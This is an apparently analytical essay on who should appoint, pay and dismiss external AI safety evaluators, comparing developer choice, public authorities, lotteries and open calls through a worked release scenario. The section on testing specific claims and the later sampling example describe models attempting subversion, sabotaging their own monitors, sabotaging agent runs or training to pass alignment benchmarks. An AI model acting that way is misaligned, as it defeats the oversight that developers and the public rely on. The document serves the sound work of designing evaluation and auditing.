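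### The view that the appointing party shapes everything else

The calculation assumes that access and publication don't depend on who picks the tester. People who think selection matters most would reject that assumption, because a developer that can pick and drop testers can also choose ones who accept its terms on access and publication.

Suppose eight firms can test a model for biological risks, and two of them refuse any contract that includes a veto. The developer hires one of the other six without pressuring anyone, but the two that refused now have no unreleased models to practise on, and next year one of them may decide to accept a veto. Testers who already have access face a similar choice, as METR did when it made concessions to stay on good terms with the companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

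Developers don't always restrict what external testers can report. Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings of METR's embedded team, and OpenAI let Apollo and Transluce describe the limits of their access. Both companies were under heavy public scrutiny at the time, and a well-known evaluator could bargain. A little-known tester, or one working with a developer under little scrutiny, might get much worse terms.

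In some other industries, the right to appoint an inspector comes with a right of entry. Charnock and colleagues describe several American examples in their paper on embedded assessments. A company can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the plant's manager can't revoke their access. A federal banking regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The European Commission can similarly appoint AI experts and demand access for them.

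The British institute had no such power, so the White House could interrupt its access even though no developer had chosen its staff. This suggests that the power to dismiss testers matters more than the power to pick them. A developer that picks a firm for three years and can't cancel the contract has less influence over the second year's report than one that can dismiss a firm the government chose at any time.

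### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

The open letter of 18 September 2026 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets out five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies:

- Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and don't reward them for particular findings.
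- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. A company may redact only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and has a limited time to do so.
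- Companies don't retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories don't discuss who should choose the evaluators. They ask the companies to embed several organisations, which in practice leaves the choice to the companies. They also don't say whether declining to renew an agreement counts as retaliation. A company could drop a harsh evaluator and say it wanted a fresh perspective, and the evaluator would struggle to prove otherwise.

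### AEF-1

The letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluations, as one example of suitable terms. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when a tester needs each kind of access, so an evaluator and a developer could still disagree about what is sufficient.

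SecureBio says it follows the standard, which it helped develop, by asking developers for a version of the model close to the finished product and another without safeguards, and by telling readers if its access was inadequate. It chooses its own methods and discloses whether a developer paid its costs. Developers see its public reports in advance and can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on shared questions than on private ones, the shared ones may have leaked into its training.

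SecureBio could follow these rules no matter who appointed it. They make it harder for whoever appoints SecureBio to distort its report, but they don't affect whether SecureBio gets the job.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes captured evaluators look independent. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

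According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses such job offers, as well as recent employment and past consulting. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they test has an ownership stake in them, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. The Forum could fix these gaps by adding questions and prohibitions. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that companies can use future access to influence current evaluations, is harder to address, because even an evaluator who discloses every job offer and investment knows that the developer will decide whom to invite next time.

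### Who has other business with the developer

The letter's condition on commercial business is easier to check than most of the others, because some of the relevant facts are public.

Accenture appears to fail, because it was already one of Anthropic's large customers. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a relationship of that size very likely qualifies.

METR passes because it takes no money from AI companies and its free use of their models isn't commercial business in the ordinary sense. Transluce also passes, since its OpenAI pilot is unpaid.

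Apollo Research is a less clear case. According to its published norms, it asks the organisations it tests for market-rate pay but refuses pay that depends on results. A fee for an evaluation isn't *other* business, so it wouldn't break the condition, but a large sale to OpenAI of Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, would. Goodfire is even harder to classify, because its evaluation consists largely of helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models. If OpenAI pays for that help, the evaluation and the commercial business are nearly the same thing.

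An evaluator can also refuse such money altogether. The auditing institute AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind, and it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But evaluators who refuse the companies' money usually need donors, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors so that no single funder is essential, which would let an auditor risk offending one of them.

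### Audits with stated levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social problems such as chatbot addiction or encouragement of self-harm. If self-harm were on a standard list, a developer would find it harder to overlook users with eating disorders.

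Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much the auditors relied on the company's word:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

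These levels describe how well auditors could check the company but don't account for leniency. An auditor could read every internal document and still give the company the benefit of the doubt on each difficult question.

The paper proposes separate rules for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. This last rule assumes that companies will still choose their auditors. It could stop a company from hiring whichever firm accepts the weakest contract, but the company could still choose, among firms with identical contracts, the one known for the mildest audits.

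*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That threat might deter a firm from writing a worthless report, but it would do less about a competent firm that is consistently a little too generous.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses more on who chooses the testers. It objects that safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, and proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence.

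### Testing specific claims

Another way to limit a tester's discretion is to give it a precise claim to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. To continue safely, a developer must be able to claim with confidence that:

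1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

Evaluators would then try to confirm or refute each claim. Some of the claims require little judgement, so a lenient evaluator would have little influence on the result. For example, a single transcript of a model sabotaging its own monitor would refute the claim that it never attempted subversion, no matter who hired the person who found it. The claim about the model's tendencies requires more judgement, because two evaluators may disagree about whether the red teaming was strong enough.

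This design would work no matter who appoints the evaluators, so it leaves open who should choose them. And if a company makes no claim about how its chatbot treats teenagers, evaluators have nothing to refute on that subject.

Cotra thinks talk of verifying claims is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. If Cotra is right, evaluators will often have to make broad judgements, so it will matter more who they are. Publishing the underlying evidence would let readers check those judgements.

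### Access is not evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators desks, laptops and transcripts. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure such access produces useful results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking the same two questions about any AI evaluation that scientists ask about an experiment: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does the measurement support?

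Suppose an embedded evaluator reads 10,000 transcripts of AI agents at work and finds no sabotage. If the transcripts are a random sample and the evaluator would recognise sabotage, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. But if the company runs its agents 10 million times a week, the result is still consistent with almost 3,000 acts of sabotage a week. Even with excellent access, the evaluator can't conclude that sabotage never happens.

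If the developer selected the 10,000 transcripts, the evaluator couldn't draw even the weaker conclusion, and choosing the evaluator by lottery wouldn't fix this. Whoever appoints the evaluator therefore also needs to make sure that the evaluator, not the developer, draws the sample.

### The four ways of choosing compared

The table shows how each system usually works, though the details vary. Nobody seems to run a lottery for AI testers yet, so the lottery column describes a proposal.

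| | Developer | Public authority | Lottery | Open call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | The developer | Officials, who may appoint outsiders | Chance, from a list that someone else approves | Testers volunteer, and the organiser may screen them |
| Who sets the scope | The developer, with some freedom for testers | The authority | The body that runs the lottery | The organiser, by deciding what earns a prize |
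| Who pays | The developer, or the tester's donors | Usually taxpayers | A pooled fund | The organiser or sponsors, often only for success |
| Who controls publication | Often the developer, though some agreements allow only narrow redactions | The authority, which may keep the report secret | The tester, with narrow redactions | The organiser's rules, from lasting secrecy to publication after a short delay |
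| Who can dismiss | The developer | The authority, but the developer can withdraw access unless the law forbids it | The body that runs the lottery, for a stated reason | The organiser, or a developer that closes accounts |
| Speed | Fast | Slow, unless teams are ready in advance | Moderate | Fast to start, but mostly after release |
| Depth of access | From a chat window to nearly that of an employee | Very deep where the law requires it | Deep only if a law or contract guarantees it | Usually shallow |
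| Breadth of threats | What the developer thinks of | What the government cares about | Depends on the list and the fields drawn | Wide, but skewed towards people who enjoy contests |
| Main weakness | Testers need the developer's goodwill | Political pressure and too few experts | Too few qualified firms | It can't safely give everyone deep access |

No column is best in every row, which is a reason to combine them.

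### One release with several kinds of testers

One way to divide the work is by the Frontier Model Forum's three purposes for outside assessment. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 12 weeks, and early results show it is much better at biology than the last one.

For the first four weeks, the developer supplements its staff with 20 experts of its own choice, most of them biologists. Each uses a helpful-only version of the model for 40 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $120,000. This addresses the concern that outsiders will waste scarce time because they don't know where the model has changed. The experts find that this version can correct serious errors in protocols for growing pathogens. The developer adds a filter and claims that it blocks at least 99% of requests for such help.

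The developer may invite experts it favours. It therefore can't present this stage as independent confirmation in the system card, and the experts' transcripts go to the next team.

In week five, a public authority picks a biology firm by lottery from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any whose staff took part in the first stage. A pooled fund pays the firm $1 million for eight weeks of work, and the firm gets the same access as the developer's own risk assessors. The developer can object to the firm for a stated reason but can't dismiss it. This addresses the concern that a tester will soften its findings to get rehired, or that the developer will look for a tester likely to write a mild report.

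The firm sends 1,000 dangerous requests of its own, and 40 get through, so it reports that the filter blocks about 96% of them, not 99%. It also compares the experts' transcripts with the draft system card and finds that the developer has left out one of the experts' more worrying results. The developer can delay the release to improve the filter, or go ahead and let the public read both figures. Both options have drawbacks for the developer, whose engineers have also had to spend time explaining the system to a firm that had never seen it before.

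After the launch, the developer opens a three-month call with $300,000 in prizes. It reserves a third of the money for harms that nobody has listed, and gives contestants a safe harbour. This addresses the worry that all the earlier testers had the same blind spots. In the third week, the nurse in Manila finds the dangerous advice about insulin. The drawback, apart from the prizes and the judges' time, is that patients have already been using the model for three weeks.

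A large developer could easily afford the three stages, which cost $1.42 million before administration. Finding enough firms would be harder. If six developers each released four models a year, they would need 24 eight-week evaluations in biology alone, enough to occupy four teams for 48 weeks each. If the lottery covered only one major release per developer each year, one team could do the work, but a lottery still needs several firms to draw from.

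A mixed design can also leave gaps between its parts. The experts may assume that the drawn firm will test how the model talks to distressed users, while the firm assumes that contestants will do it later. To prevent this, the developer could publish a list before launch showing which team tested each risk and which risks nobody tested. The authority could then order the missing tests before release.
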